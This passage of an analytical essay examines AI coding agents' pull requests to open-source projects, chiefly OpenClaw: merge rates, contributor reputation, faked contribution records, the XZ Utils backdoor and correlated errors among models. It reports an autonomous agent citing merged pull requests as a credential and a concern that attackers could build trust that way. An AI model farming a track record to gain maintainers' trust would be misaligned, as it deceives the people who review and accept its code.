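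Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) also linked a pull request's outcome to its submitter in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*. They fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, using 64 features of each, and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most for both agents and people.

Few of the AIDev projects had a workload close to OpenClaw's. Repositories in the smaller AIDev set averaged 12 agent pull requests over about seven months, while OpenClaw received 12 every 36 minutes in February.

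Russo measured how much depends on the project. Suppose one project settles three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another takes 20, 40 and 80 hours. The waits vary within each project, but most of the variation is between the two. A statistical model can separate the two parts, and the share that lies between projects is

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between projects and σ² the variance among pull requests in the same project. For the time that agents' pull requests took to merge or close, this share was 0.39, even after Russo allowed for the size of the change, the agent and the visible features of the project.

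Russo compared agents with people in 280 repositories that had enough pull requests from both. The variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people, and rejections showed the same pattern. Knowing the project therefore helps more in predicting what happens to an agent's pull request than to a person's. A merge rate pooled from 2,807 projects is a poor guide to the rate in any one of them, and OpenClaw is an unusual project.

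A fairer test of the agent compares pull requests from the same authors and projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares pull requests made with Claude Code with human ones, and Farrag notes that it matched them in this way. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The Claude Code rate was about seven percentage points lower, whereas OpenClaw's merge rate fell by almost 39 points when the crowd of contributors arrived.

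The pull requests that OpenClaw rejected could still easily include a larger share of bad code than the AIDev samples. Developers who work on a project know what it needs and can discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone sees them, while a stranger may submit the first one. The low merge rate can't show how much of the rejected code was bad.

### What a merge shows

A merged pull request doesn't prove that the agent did good work unaided, either. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged ones. In 28, the agent had revised its code after a reviewer's comments, and in another 28 a reviewer had added code before merging. Another 288 showed no sign of feedback, and the remaining 20 were unclear. The share with human help may be much higher on OpenClaw, where maintainers routinely rewrite what they receive. The original pull request could count as a success or a rejection, depending on how the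 maintainer rewrites it.

Merged code can also introduce new problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers 438 refactors by agents. Projects merged 322 of them, of which 129 (40%) triggered new warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and untidy style, and 27 (8%) triggered new warnings from Bandit, which looks for security weaknesses. Many such warnings are trivial, so the maintainers may have been right to merge anyway, but they clearly didn't require clean results.

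Merge rates also don't follow how well an agent explains its changes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used a classifier to check whether the message attached to each change described both what had changed and why. Averaged over the types of change, 68% of Claude Code's messages passed, compared with 32% of Codex's, although Codex had by far the highest merge rate.

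Measuring the quality of a change directly would be better, but it is hard. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) built a tool to check whether a pull request comes with evidence that the change works, such as a test for each piece of new logic. In 1,454 matched pairs from the same repositories, the tool flagged missing evidence less often for agents than for people, the opposite of what Dautovi and Wu expected. However, the tool's results matched human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence, and the two human raters barely agreed with each other. Dautovi and Wu suspect that the tool partly rewarded good presentation, which agents are very good at.

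### Do refactors win because they need understanding?

OpenClaw merged 35% of refactors but only 9% of features. Bathija takes this as a sign that the work that passes review requires an understanding that agents lack on their own. If that were true in general, agents' refactors should have a low merge rate in other projects, or at least a much lower one than refactors by humans.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives merge rates by type of change for 7,156 of the AIDev pull requests. It includes only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licences, and only those that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. Rahman and colleagues cover almost all of the smaller AIDev set, including pull requests nobody had looked at. They report each agent separately, and weighting their rates by the number of pull requests gives an overall rate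 for each type of change.

| Type of change | Reviewed and closed (Pinna and colleagues) | All opened (from Rahman and colleagues) | OpenClaw (Bathija) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 82% | 84% | no figure |
| Refactors | 71% | 70% | 35% |
| Features | 66% | 71% | 9% |
| Bug fixes | 66% | 65% | no figure |

Agents' refactors merge about as often as their features. Refactors have a small advantage that doesn't show in the overall figures, because Codex, which has a high merge rate, wrote a larger share of the features. Devin, Cursor and Copilot did better with refactors, by 3, 5 and 10 percentage points, while Codex and Claude Code did slightly worse. Copilot had the largest gap, but its refactors were only 1.3 times as likely to merge as its features, while OpenClaw's were almost four times as likely. LogicStar, a company with a dashboard of GitHub pull requests, also reports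 similar merge rates for cleanup, refactoring and additions.

Projects in this dataset merged about 1,600 refactors by agents. Many probably needed little understanding. Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' refactors were mostly small and local. A refactor such as renaming a function in twenty files suits an agent well because the existing tests will show whether anything broke. A new feature has no existing tests, and the maintainers also have to decide whether they want it.

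Bathija's one example of deep understanding comes from claude-mem, a tool outside OpenClaw that gives Claude Code a memory. The tool has an unusual design, in which a separate session records the agent's actions. Bathija argues that an agent told only to "build a memory system" wouldn't have arrived at that design. That may be true, but building a memory system is adding a feature, not refactoring, so the example supports careful design in general rather than refactors over features.

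### What if maintainers wrote the refactors?

The 35% could also come from the mix of authors. Suppose maintainers' own refactors merge at 90% and outsiders' at 8%. If maintainers write a third of all the refactors, the combined merge rate is

⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 8% ≈ 35%

Outsiders would then have no advantage from sending refactors, since their 8% is slightly below the 9% for features.

For this explanation to also fit the 9% merge rate for features, maintainers could have written only about 1.2% of the features, assuming the same two merge rates. That division of labour seems strange, but it could happen if outsiders sent a great many features and few refactors. For example, if maintainers wrote 18 of 1,500 features and 20 of 60 refactors in a week, the merge rates would be 9% for features and 35% for refactors.

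By those numbers, each of the 17 maintainers listed in OpenClaw's contributing guide in early March would have opened about one feature and one refactor a week. That is very little for people who run several agents at once. If they had opened ten features each, the overall merge rate for features would have been about 17%. The explanation therefore works only if maintainers rarely used pull requests for features at the time, which is possible because people with write access can often add code directly. It also requires that Bathija included maintainers in the count.

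### OpenClaw's own rules for features and refactors

OpenClaw's contribution rules also affect the comparison. Contributors were told to start a discussion before sending a new feature, so maintainers could turn down one that arrived without any, however good its code was. This rule is in an undated early copy of the contribution guide, which can't be older than 30 January 2026 because it uses the name OpenClaw, and in the guide for version 2026.3.8, from early March. It therefore probably applied to many of the features in Bathija's data.

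The rule for refactors is newer and stricter. Version 2026.3.8 doesn't contain it, but by 22 March OpenClaw's guide ruled out refactor-only pull requests unless a maintainer had explicitly asked for one as part of a concrete fix. By July, according to OpenClaw's documentation, Barnacle could also act on refactors with no link to a maintainer's involvement.

If Bathija's data end in February, the refactor rule had no effect on the 35%. If they run until the post appeared in May, the rule applied for about half of the period after the January surge and could have raised or lowered the merge rate. Outsiders who followed it would have sent refactors only when a maintainer requested them, and those should merge often, but outsiders who ignored it would have lowered the rate.

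The timing also casts doubt on Bathija's explanation. A few weeks after the peak, the maintainers refused refactors from outsiders as a class, which they would have had little reason to do if those refactors had been showing unusually deep understanding.

Other projects had similar rules long before coding agents. *[Docs] Update CONTRIBUTING.md to reduce unnecessary review workload* (2017), a proposal to the developers of Bitcoin's main software, would have told new contributors not to send refactors. The proposed text states, as Bathija does, that refactoring takes experience, because the author has to know where code belongs. It also mentions that everyone else with an open pull request may have to adapt their changes to the reorganised code. OpenClaw had more than 3,400 open pull requests in mid-February, so even an excellent refactor could have created a lot of this work.

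Anyone could test the two explanations using the public repository. GitHub shows whether an author is an owner, member or collaborator of a project, so they could remove the insiders' pull requests, check which of the remaining refactors a maintainer had asked for, and recalculate the merge rates. Farrag used the same label as GitHub reported it on the day of collection. People who sent refactors to OpenClaw as outsiders in February and later became maintainers could therefore be labelled insiders now, and anyone repeating the count would need the old lists of maintainers to correct for that.

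## Whether a contributor's record predicts the next contribution

Those old lists of maintainers would also help to test Bathija's conclusion about reputation. OpenClaw merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-timers, 10.3% from people with two to five and 18.6% from people with five or more. Maintainers who filter by reputation would produce this pattern, but it could arise without filtering.

### What could produce the pattern

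There are at least four possible explanations:

- Contributors learn the project's code and customs, so their later pull requests are better.
- Careless contributors give up sooner, so the people who remain were better from the start.
- Maintainers favour names they know, or get round to them first.
- Maintainers send many pull requests themselves and can merge their own, which raises the rate for the group with five or more.

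Dropout alone could make the merge rate rise from contributors' first pull requests to their later ones, even if nobody improves and maintainers ignore who sent each one. Suppose 9% of newcomers are careful, and maintainers merge 40% of their pull requests and 5% of everyone else's. After each pull request, a careful contributor has an 80% chance of sending another, while the rest have a 50% chance. Careful contributors would then make up a larger share of those sending later pull requests.

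| Pull request | Share from careful contributors | Merge rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9% | 8% |
| Second | 14% | 10% |
| Fifth | 39% | 19% |

Other assumptions would fit OpenClaw's rates just as well, so this doesn't show that dropout is the real cause.

The counting method can also create a gradient. Bathija doesn't say whether people were grouped by how many pull requests they had sent at the time or by their total at the end. If it was the total, having pull requests accepted could have moved people into higher groups by making them more likely to send more. In *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, Legay, Decan and Mens (2018) found that contributors to Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, sent another pull request 85.6% of the time after an acceptance and 73.0% of the time after a rejection. Suppose people returned to OpenClaw at those rates, and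 every pull request had the same 9.3% chance of being merged. People who stopped after one would have a merge rate of about 5%, and those who continued would have a rate of about 11% on their first, even though all the contributors were equally good. A maintainer couldn't use this difference to judge a new pull request, because nobody knows when it arrives whether its author will send more.

This problem affected the data in *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues, 2026), a study of 464 cybersecurity projects up to May 2022. People who had worked in many communities of projects seemed to do better when they contributed outside their own, but a merged pull request also added a community to its author's total. When the team counted only the communities each person had worked in before opening the pull request, the advantage disappeared.

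An analyst could separate most of the explanations using OpenClaw's public records. They would first remove everyone who was a maintainer at the time, then count the pull requests each author had sent before each new one. Comparing people's later work with their own earlier work would remove most of the effect of dropout. If the merge rate still rose, the cause could be practice or favouritism. To tell those apart, reviewers would have to judge the same changes with the names hidden, which nobody seems to have tried on OpenClaw.

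### Research from before coding agents

Most of the research on contributors' records covers a period when writing a pull request took real effort. Legay, Decan and Mens studied Ansible and two other large projects, Rails (for building websites) and Kubernetes (for running programs across many servers).

| Project | Acceptance rate, everyone's first pull request | Acceptance rate, first 50 from people who sent at least 50 | Return after acceptance | Return after rejection |
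| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ansible | 54.2% | 80.0% | 85.6% | 73.0% |
| Rails | 61.3% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| Kubernetes | 49.1% | 74.3% | 95.5% | 88.2% |

The acceptance rates rise steeply, but the two columns cover different people, so the rise reflects both contributors improving with practice and less successful ones dropping out. Legay and colleagues found that acceptance rates could be high or low, and were hard to predict, among contributors with only a few pull requests, the group maintainers most need help judging.

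The return rates don't prove that rejection drives people away either, because they include every pull request, and regular contributors both succeed and return more often. dparkmit looked only at people's first pull requests to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, and found that 41.9% came back after a merge and 41.4% after a rejection. Weak contributors may still leave sooner, but at LiteLLM a first rejection doesn't seem to be the reason.

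The best evidence about maintainers' own work comes from *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which covers 3.3 million decided pull requests from 11,230 projects. In 43.6% of cases, the author also merged or closed the pull request, and 85.7% of those authors were core members. So core members decided their own pull requests in about 37% of all cases. If maintainers wrote a tenth of the pull requests from OpenClaw's most frequent contributors, and merged them all, that would be enough to erase the group's advantage.

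Zhang and colleagues also modelled the odds of a merge. Being a core member raised the odds, and sending a first pull request lowered them. When they included only pull requests decided by someone other than the author, neither effect was distinguishable from zero, though the number of earlier pull requests still had a small positive effect. That model used only 91,874 pull requests, and in a larger comparison core members kept part of their advantage. The models also left out the author's past success rate because it was too closely tied to core membership. They suggest that much of the apparent value of experience comes from insiders handling their own work, though they don't show that records are useless.

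The gap between insiders and outsiders is much smaller in the projects around Galaxy, a platform for analysing scientific data, than at nf-core. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports Galaxy merge rates of 90.82% for members and owners and 84.40% for others.

In other research, the author's record mattered more. *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (2020) found that, in popular JavaScript packages, the number of pull requests a contributor had already sent and the share accepted were among the strongest predictors of whether a new one would be accepted. The benefit of sending more eventually levelled off. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) cites conflicting results on social ties. Some research found that maintainers treated members and outsiders equally, while other research found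 that people known to the core team did better.

Where someone earned their record also matters. Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues found that for people contributing outside their home community, having had write access to the project raised the predicted merge rate from 68.8% to 83%. Earlier pull requests to the same project also helped, but having worked in many other communities didn't. Meijer (2023), in a master's thesis, found that experience elsewhere in the same software ecosystem did improve a contributor's chances, especially for first-timers. Both results could be right, because Meijer counted activity such as reporting issues and working with experienced developers, not just the number of communities. Still, Gomez Tejeiro's result is a reason to doubt that a reputation earned in one project will carry over to another.

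### Records in the age of agents

Agents also have track records. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers agents' pull requests meant to make programs run faster, and breaks down their acceptance rate by how many pull requests from the same agent the project had already merged.

| The project's history with the agent | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- |
| Never seen it | 37% |
| Seen it, merged nothing | 31% |
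| Merged 1 to 4 | 51% |
| Merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
| Merged 20 or more | 70% |

This looks like OpenClaw's gradient, but an agent doesn't gain practice from its earlier pull requests as a person does, though its users might, and its maker may release better versions. Much of the difference probably comes from the projects, so an agent's good record may simply mean that it has worked where maintainers readily accept agents' pull requests. Where maintainers had merged at most 40% of earlier pull requests from all agents, they accepted 33% of these fixes, compared with 84% where they had merged over 90%.

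*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.9% said the author's track record affects their initial trust in a pull request written by a person. Track record wasn't an answer option for AI-written pull requests. For those, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person prompting the AI, and 32.3% chose the tool's reputation.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked reviewers what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, apparently in the same survey. Only 23.4% rated an active GitHub profile as highly or extremely influential, compared with 82.4% for a professional response to feedback and 81.2% for evidence of testing. The reviewers were describing their own habits, and a familiar name may influence them more than they realise. Contributors can respond to feedback only after someone has given it, so reviewers can't use those responses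 to decide which pull requests to read first.

### What refusing newcomers would cost

If OpenClaw refused every pull request from first-time contributors, about 8 of every 100 it turned away would be ones its maintainers would have merged. First-timers sent so many pull requests that the project would lose many contributions this way.

If the three merge rates and the overall 9.3% cover the same pull requests, they limit how many could have come from first-timers. That number is lowest if everyone else was in the middle group and highest if everyone else was in the most frequent group.

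| Limit | First-timers' share of pull requests | First-timers' share of merges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 48% | 42% |
| Upper | 89% | 79% |

By refusing first-timers in a February week, OpenClaw would therefore have lost between 133 and 249 of its roughly 316 merges. At the lower limit, it would have avoided 48% of the reviewing and lost 42% of the merges. Refusing 48% of pull requests at random would have lost 48% of the merges, so refusing first-timers is only slightly better than chance.

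A contributor's record is more useful for deciding which pull requests to review first. If each review took ten minutes, maintainers would spend about 54 minutes reviewing for each pull request they merged from contributors with five or more, and 122 minutes for each one from first-time contributors. They would still reject more than four in five of the frequent contributors' pull requests.

Some of the lost merges might not matter much. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. But regular contributors also start with a first pull request, and maintainers can't easily tell which newcomers will stay. Among people who ever had a pull request merged in dparkmit's eighteen projects, 84% succeeded on their first attempt, and refusing all first attempts would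 have turned them away.

Simple features of a pull request don't help much in choosing among newcomers. Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, examined 1,117 newcomers' attempts at beginner tasks. Neither the size of the change nor the length of the description was associated with whether the pull request merged.

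### How people fake a record

OpenClaw used to show badges with how many of a contributor's pull requests had been merged, and maintainers read them as a sign of trust. Vincent Koc told GitHub that people copied other contributors' pull requests to earn these badges. Maintainers then had to work out which version was the original. With thousands of pull requests waiting, a copy could easily reach a reviewer first.

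A count of merges also favors people who submit more pull requests. At the first-timers' merge rate of 8.2%, the person who sent 106 pull requests in a day could expect about nine merges, more than someone who sent four excellent ones and had them all merged.

2ndSetAI's *Good Egg*, a tool that scores people who open pull requests, avoids this by using a rate. Earlier versions also used a person's network of contributions, but the default score is now only their merged pull requests divided by all those merged or closed. But the rate depends on where people contribute. Someone with eight of ten pull requests merged elsewhere would fall from 80% to 53% after five rejections at OpenClaw. People who want a high score would do better to send trivial fixes to welcoming projects.

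People faked contribution records before agents arrived in large numbers. In June 2024, *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) passed on a warning from maintainers about accounts that commented on or approved already closed issues and pull requests. This takes almost no effort and makes an account look active in well-known projects.

By February 2026, an agent was using its own record as a credential. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. The sender called itself Kai Gritun, said it was an autonomous agent and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw". At OpenClaw's overall merge rate, six merges would take about 65 pull requests. A person used to need months to write that many, but an automated factory could send them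 in a day. The email doesn't show that Kai Gritun's code was bad or its intentions hostile, but Socket is concerned that an attacker could build trust in the same way.

Projects could look for signs that are harder to fake, such as how contributors respond to review. But *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that if AI tools judge those signs, faking them may be as easy as faking the contributions.

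### The XZ Utils attack

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. For about two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful patches and gradually took on more responsibility. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to share the job. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, hid a backdoor in two releases. The backdoor could have given an attacker control of many servers, but a Microsoft engineer discovered it while investigating slow logins, before the releases had spread widely.

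Jia Tan had an excellent record of accepted work, and most of that work was real. A good record can show that someone is able to write good code, but an attacker who needs such a record has a strong reason to write good code until the attack. Such attacks are rare, so this case is weak evidence about the average contributor. The risk matters much more when deciding who gets to merge code or publish releases than when deciding whose pull request to read next. Few contributors get that far; in dparkmit's data, at most about 1 in 80 of those with a merged pull request ever received write access.

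### Would personal vouching solve this?

Supporters of Vouch can reply that maintainers can base trust on personal judgment instead of a count of pull requests. With personal vouching, contributors don't earn a badge by copying somebody's pull request or get closer to approval by sending a hundred. A maintainer can ask questions and notice when the answers make no sense. OpenClaw's own maintainers often got noticed this way. Koc told GitHub that he got Steinberger's attention by working on security, and Val Alexander started by answering people's questions in the community's voice chat.

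Research from before agents also gives some support to vouching within a single project, since a contributor's relationship with that project predicted success and their wider experience didn't. The same finding is a reason to be careful about sharing lists between projects.

Vouching deals well with inflated counts but not with a patient attacker. The maintainer of XZ Utils had worked with Jia Tan online for about two years, and most maintainers will know far less about the people they vouch for. Vouching also relies on past behaviour to predict future contributions, because one approval covers everything the person sends afterwards.

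For OpenClaw, the main attraction of introductions would be the time saved. If every first-time pull request in one February week had started with an introduction that took a minute to read, the maintainers would have spent 27 to 51 hours reading the introductions, compared with 270 to 507 hours reviewing the pull requests. But a maintainer learns much less from a one-minute introduction than from two years of working with someone, and at XZ Utils even two years didn't let the maintainer foresee that a contributor would add a backdoor.

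## Whether coding agents make contributions alike

Bathija argues that extra people help a project find and fix bugs only if they think differently, and that people who use the same few coding agents may think alike. The evidence is the three cases in which several people sent OpenClaw the same change.

Suppose each reader of some code has a 10% chance of noticing a particular bug. Twenty readers who work independently have an 88% chance of finding it. If the twenty rely on four agents, and everyone with the same agent notices exactly the same things, the chance falls to 34%. Real users aren't that uniform, because they ask their agents different questions and run into different faults when they use the program. Their chance of finding the bug therefore depends on how alike their contributions are.

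### What Linus's law claims

Bathija credits the line about eyeballs and shallow bugs to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, but the programmer Eric Raymond wrote it. Raymond named it "Linus's Law" in *Release Early, Release Often*, his essay on how Torvalds ran the project. In his longer version, a project with enough testers and co-developers will have almost every problem characterised quickly, "and the fix obvious to someone". Torvalds objected to an earlier wording, saying that the person who finds a problem often isn't the one who fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

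Raymond's argument had already included something like Bathija's condition. He thought large groups of debuggers succeed because each person approaches a bug slightly differently and with different tools, and that this variety also reduces duplicated work. He added that Linux contributors had selected themselves by using the software, learning how it worked and producing a plausible fix, though an agent can now do the learning and produce the fix for them.

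In Raymond's experience, duplicated effort almost never caused trouble for Linux, partly because frequent releases quickly spread the fixes people had sent in. A contributor to OpenClaw in February could have missed an existing fix among more than 3,000 open pull requests.

Research gives the law little support. *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008) examined 10,454 files of the Linux kernel, 205 of which turned out to have security vulnerabilities. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if many developers had changed them, especially developers who were also changing many other files. According to *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022), later research found that files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as the rest.

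*Linus's Law* (Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, 2019) used automated tools to look for flaws in GitHub projects. In seven Java projects, more developers were associated with more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the study found no relationship between flaws and the number of forks, its stand-in for the number of developers.

None of this shows that extra developers cause bugs. Difficult and important files attract both more developers and more people looking for vulnerabilities, so some of the extra vulnerabilities may have been found because more people were looking.

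A 2014 study of the Chromium browser is closer to Bathija's point. Its abstract, on a Rochester Institute of Technology publications page, describes 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size, but files whose reviewers had worked on earlier security fixes were less likely to be. The reviewers' security experience seems to have mattered more than their number, though experience isn't the same as diversity of thought.

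### How many duplicates volume alone would produce

OpenClaw would have received many more duplicates in February even if nobody had used an agent. Suppose there are 100,000 possible tasks, all equally popular, and each pull request does one of them at random. Any two pull requests then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. December's two a week form one pair, so a match would almost never happen. February's 3,400 a week form

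3,400 × 3,399 ÷ 2 = 5,778,300 pairs

and about 58 of those pairs would match. The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of pull requests, so duplicates increase much faster than contributions do.

If tasks were equally popular, though, chance wouldn't explain groups as large as Bathija's. Among the 30,000 pull requests in Steinberger's talk, one or two tasks would get five or more by chance, but it would be practically impossible for any task to get ten.

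But real tasks aren't equally popular. If one pull request in 3,000 tried to add SearXNG, 30,000 pull requests would include ten attempts. Bathija also presumably chose the three cases because they were striking, and someone who searched tens of thousands of pull requests for the largest groups would find groups like these.

### The three groups of duplicates

People had good reason to want SearXNG. Users can run their own copy, and the documentation for PicoClaw, another AI assistant, lists it as a free option for web search. In April, a user of a third assistant, ZeroClaw, asked for it in *Propose SearXNG search support and improve Web Search robustness* (2026). The user explained that the search engine DuckDuckGo often blocks automated visitors, and that the assistant then gets empty results without an error message. People running OpenClaw could easily have had the same problem and thought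 of the same solution. The example also has little to do with Linus's law, which is about bugs, because SearXNG support is a feature.

The four identical titles, all "feat(web-search): add SearXNG as a search provider", are harder to explain by demand alone. The part before the colon is a conventional tag, so there were only a few words to choose, and a person following the style of earlier titles could choose the same ones. But four exact matches among ten or so people is a lot. Agents that summarise a change in the most conventional way would make such matches more likely, and so would copying. Vincent Koc told GitHub that some people copied other contributors' pull requests to earn badges.

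Copying could also explain the two Brave Search fixes with identical titles, since they arrived 94 minutes apart, which is long enough to copy a small change. A shared trigger, such as a new bug report or a release that broke something, could explain them too. If the six fixes had arrived at random times over nine weeks, the chance of at least two arriving within 94 minutes of each other would be only 3%. If all six had arrived at random times in the same week, the chance would be 25%. Bathija doesn't give the dates of the other four fixes.

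Public bug reports often lead several people to submit the same fix. Hugging Face reports that when someone files a visible bug in Transformers, ten or twenty pull requests attempting the same fix often appear within hours. Those contributors all learned of the bug from the same place rather than finding it independently. Bathija describes the Brave Search fixes and the deadlock discoveries as independent but doesn't mention checking whether the contributors had seen the same report.

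The deadlock is the best candidate for what Bathija means. Five people who ask the same agent to look for faults in the same code may well get the same answer. Linux had a similar problem that month. In a post on 17 May, Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" in the reports sent to the kernel's security list (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains that researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code.

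The same tools were also finding many bugs that people had missed. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that by September the number of recorded kernel vulnerabilities was climbing steeply and maintainers could barely keep up. So a project can get many more duplicates and real discoveries at the same time. OpenClaw's five contributors may also have run into the deadlock themselves, since a deadlock can freeze the program for anyone who uses it.

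In all three cases, Bathija shows that people chose the same task, and sometimes the same title, but he doesn't show that they wrote the same code. Ten people could add SearXNG in ten different ways. Anyone could check by comparing the code changes and seeing whether the pull requests link to the same bug report.

### Thirty-nine pull requests for one issue

The task explains why the 39 refactors at Hugging Face were similar, though they look like stronger evidence that coding agents make contributions alike. Someone had filed issue 43979, asking for the same mechanical change throughout the Transformers library, which needed to switch to a standard set of decorators (short labels attached to pieces of code) for recording a model's intermediate results. Each model has its own file, so the work divided into one small job per file, and 39 people each did one.

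The first of the 39 pull requests is numbered only 17 higher than the issue, so people responded quickly. Each used the same pattern because the issue asked for it, and an original approach would have been wrong. Thirty-nine careful programmers working without agents would also have sent nearly identical changes.

Merging one of them left the other 38 models unchanged, so these pull requests weren't duplicates in the ordinary sense either. The maintainers had extra reading because of how the work was divided, and they could have avoided it by making the whole change themselves with an agent.

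### Duplicates before coding agents

People sent duplicate pull requests long before agents could write them. *Looking for related discussions on GitHub Discussions* (2022) cites earlier research that collected 70,686 links between duplicates on GitHub. About 29,000 of them (41%) connected pull requests, and the rest connected issues. *Automatic Patch Linkage Detection in Code Review* (2021) describes a dataset of duplicate pull requests from 26 projects and several attempts to detect duplicates automatically. Neither paper gives duplicates as a share of all pull requests, and Bathija doesn't report that share for OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's rate can't be compared with a historical one from these sources.

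The study by Nakashima and colleagues allows a rough comparison between agents and people. Its samples of rejected pull requests include a category for changes that were rejected in favor of another solution, whether by the same author or someone else.

| Author | Rejections read | Lost to another solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 109 | 9.2% |
| Devin | 109 | 9.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 109 | 4.6% |
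| Cursor | 109 | 6.4% |
| Claude Code | 109 | 16.5% |
| All five agents | 545 | 9.2% |
| People | 109 | 15.6% |

Duplication was less common among agents than among humans, with 50 cases out of 545 against 17 out of 109. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents made contributors duplicate each other's work more, but the difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and more than 60% of the rejections in both groups had no explanation. Many of the agents' users also belonged to the project and knew what their colleagues were doing. Strangers contributing to OpenClaw mostly didn't know what others were working on, so they could have duplicated each other far more often.

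Ehsani and colleagues found a higher share of duplicates, about a quarter of the rejected pull requests they read, but they didn't compare these with pull requests written by people.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Bathija's argument depends on agents having similar blind spots, which researchers can test by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test with three wrong answers to each question, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked among those at random. They agreed substantially more often, and one pair of closely related models agreed 97% of the time. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. This suggests that better agents won't necessarily bring more variety.

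*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found a large overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would catch many people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's shared wrong answers with how often other models choose the same options. Among answer pairings in which at least one model was wrong, the share where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across its example pairs of models.

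There is a human comparison for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. When *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

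*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

### An old experiment with new programmers

Answering multiple-choice questions and making forecasts are very different from fixing OpenClaw, but researchers tested a similar question about programs in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

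In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They used 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a first screen of 200 tests. The team then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

If program *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of the inputs, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

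*P₀* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *p₄₈*)

If *P₁* is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. For these programs, that is about 115 inputs in a million. The actual number was 429, almost four times as many. Using a different agent or programming language didn't remove the overlap. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, as human programmers' shared failures had in the original experiment.

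So agents don't make mistakes independently, but people didn't either. The experiment doesn't show whether agents or people have more in common, but it does show that extra versions can help even when they share faults. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. In Bathija's terms, extra eyeballs still helped, though less than they would have if every agent had made different mistakes.

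### Whether people who use AI write the same code

People using similar models may still make different contributions, because they choose what to ask for and what to keep. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines whether finished work has become more alike, using 61,565 public submissions to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so their solutions are easy to compare.

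The clearest change was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 91.9% by May 2026.

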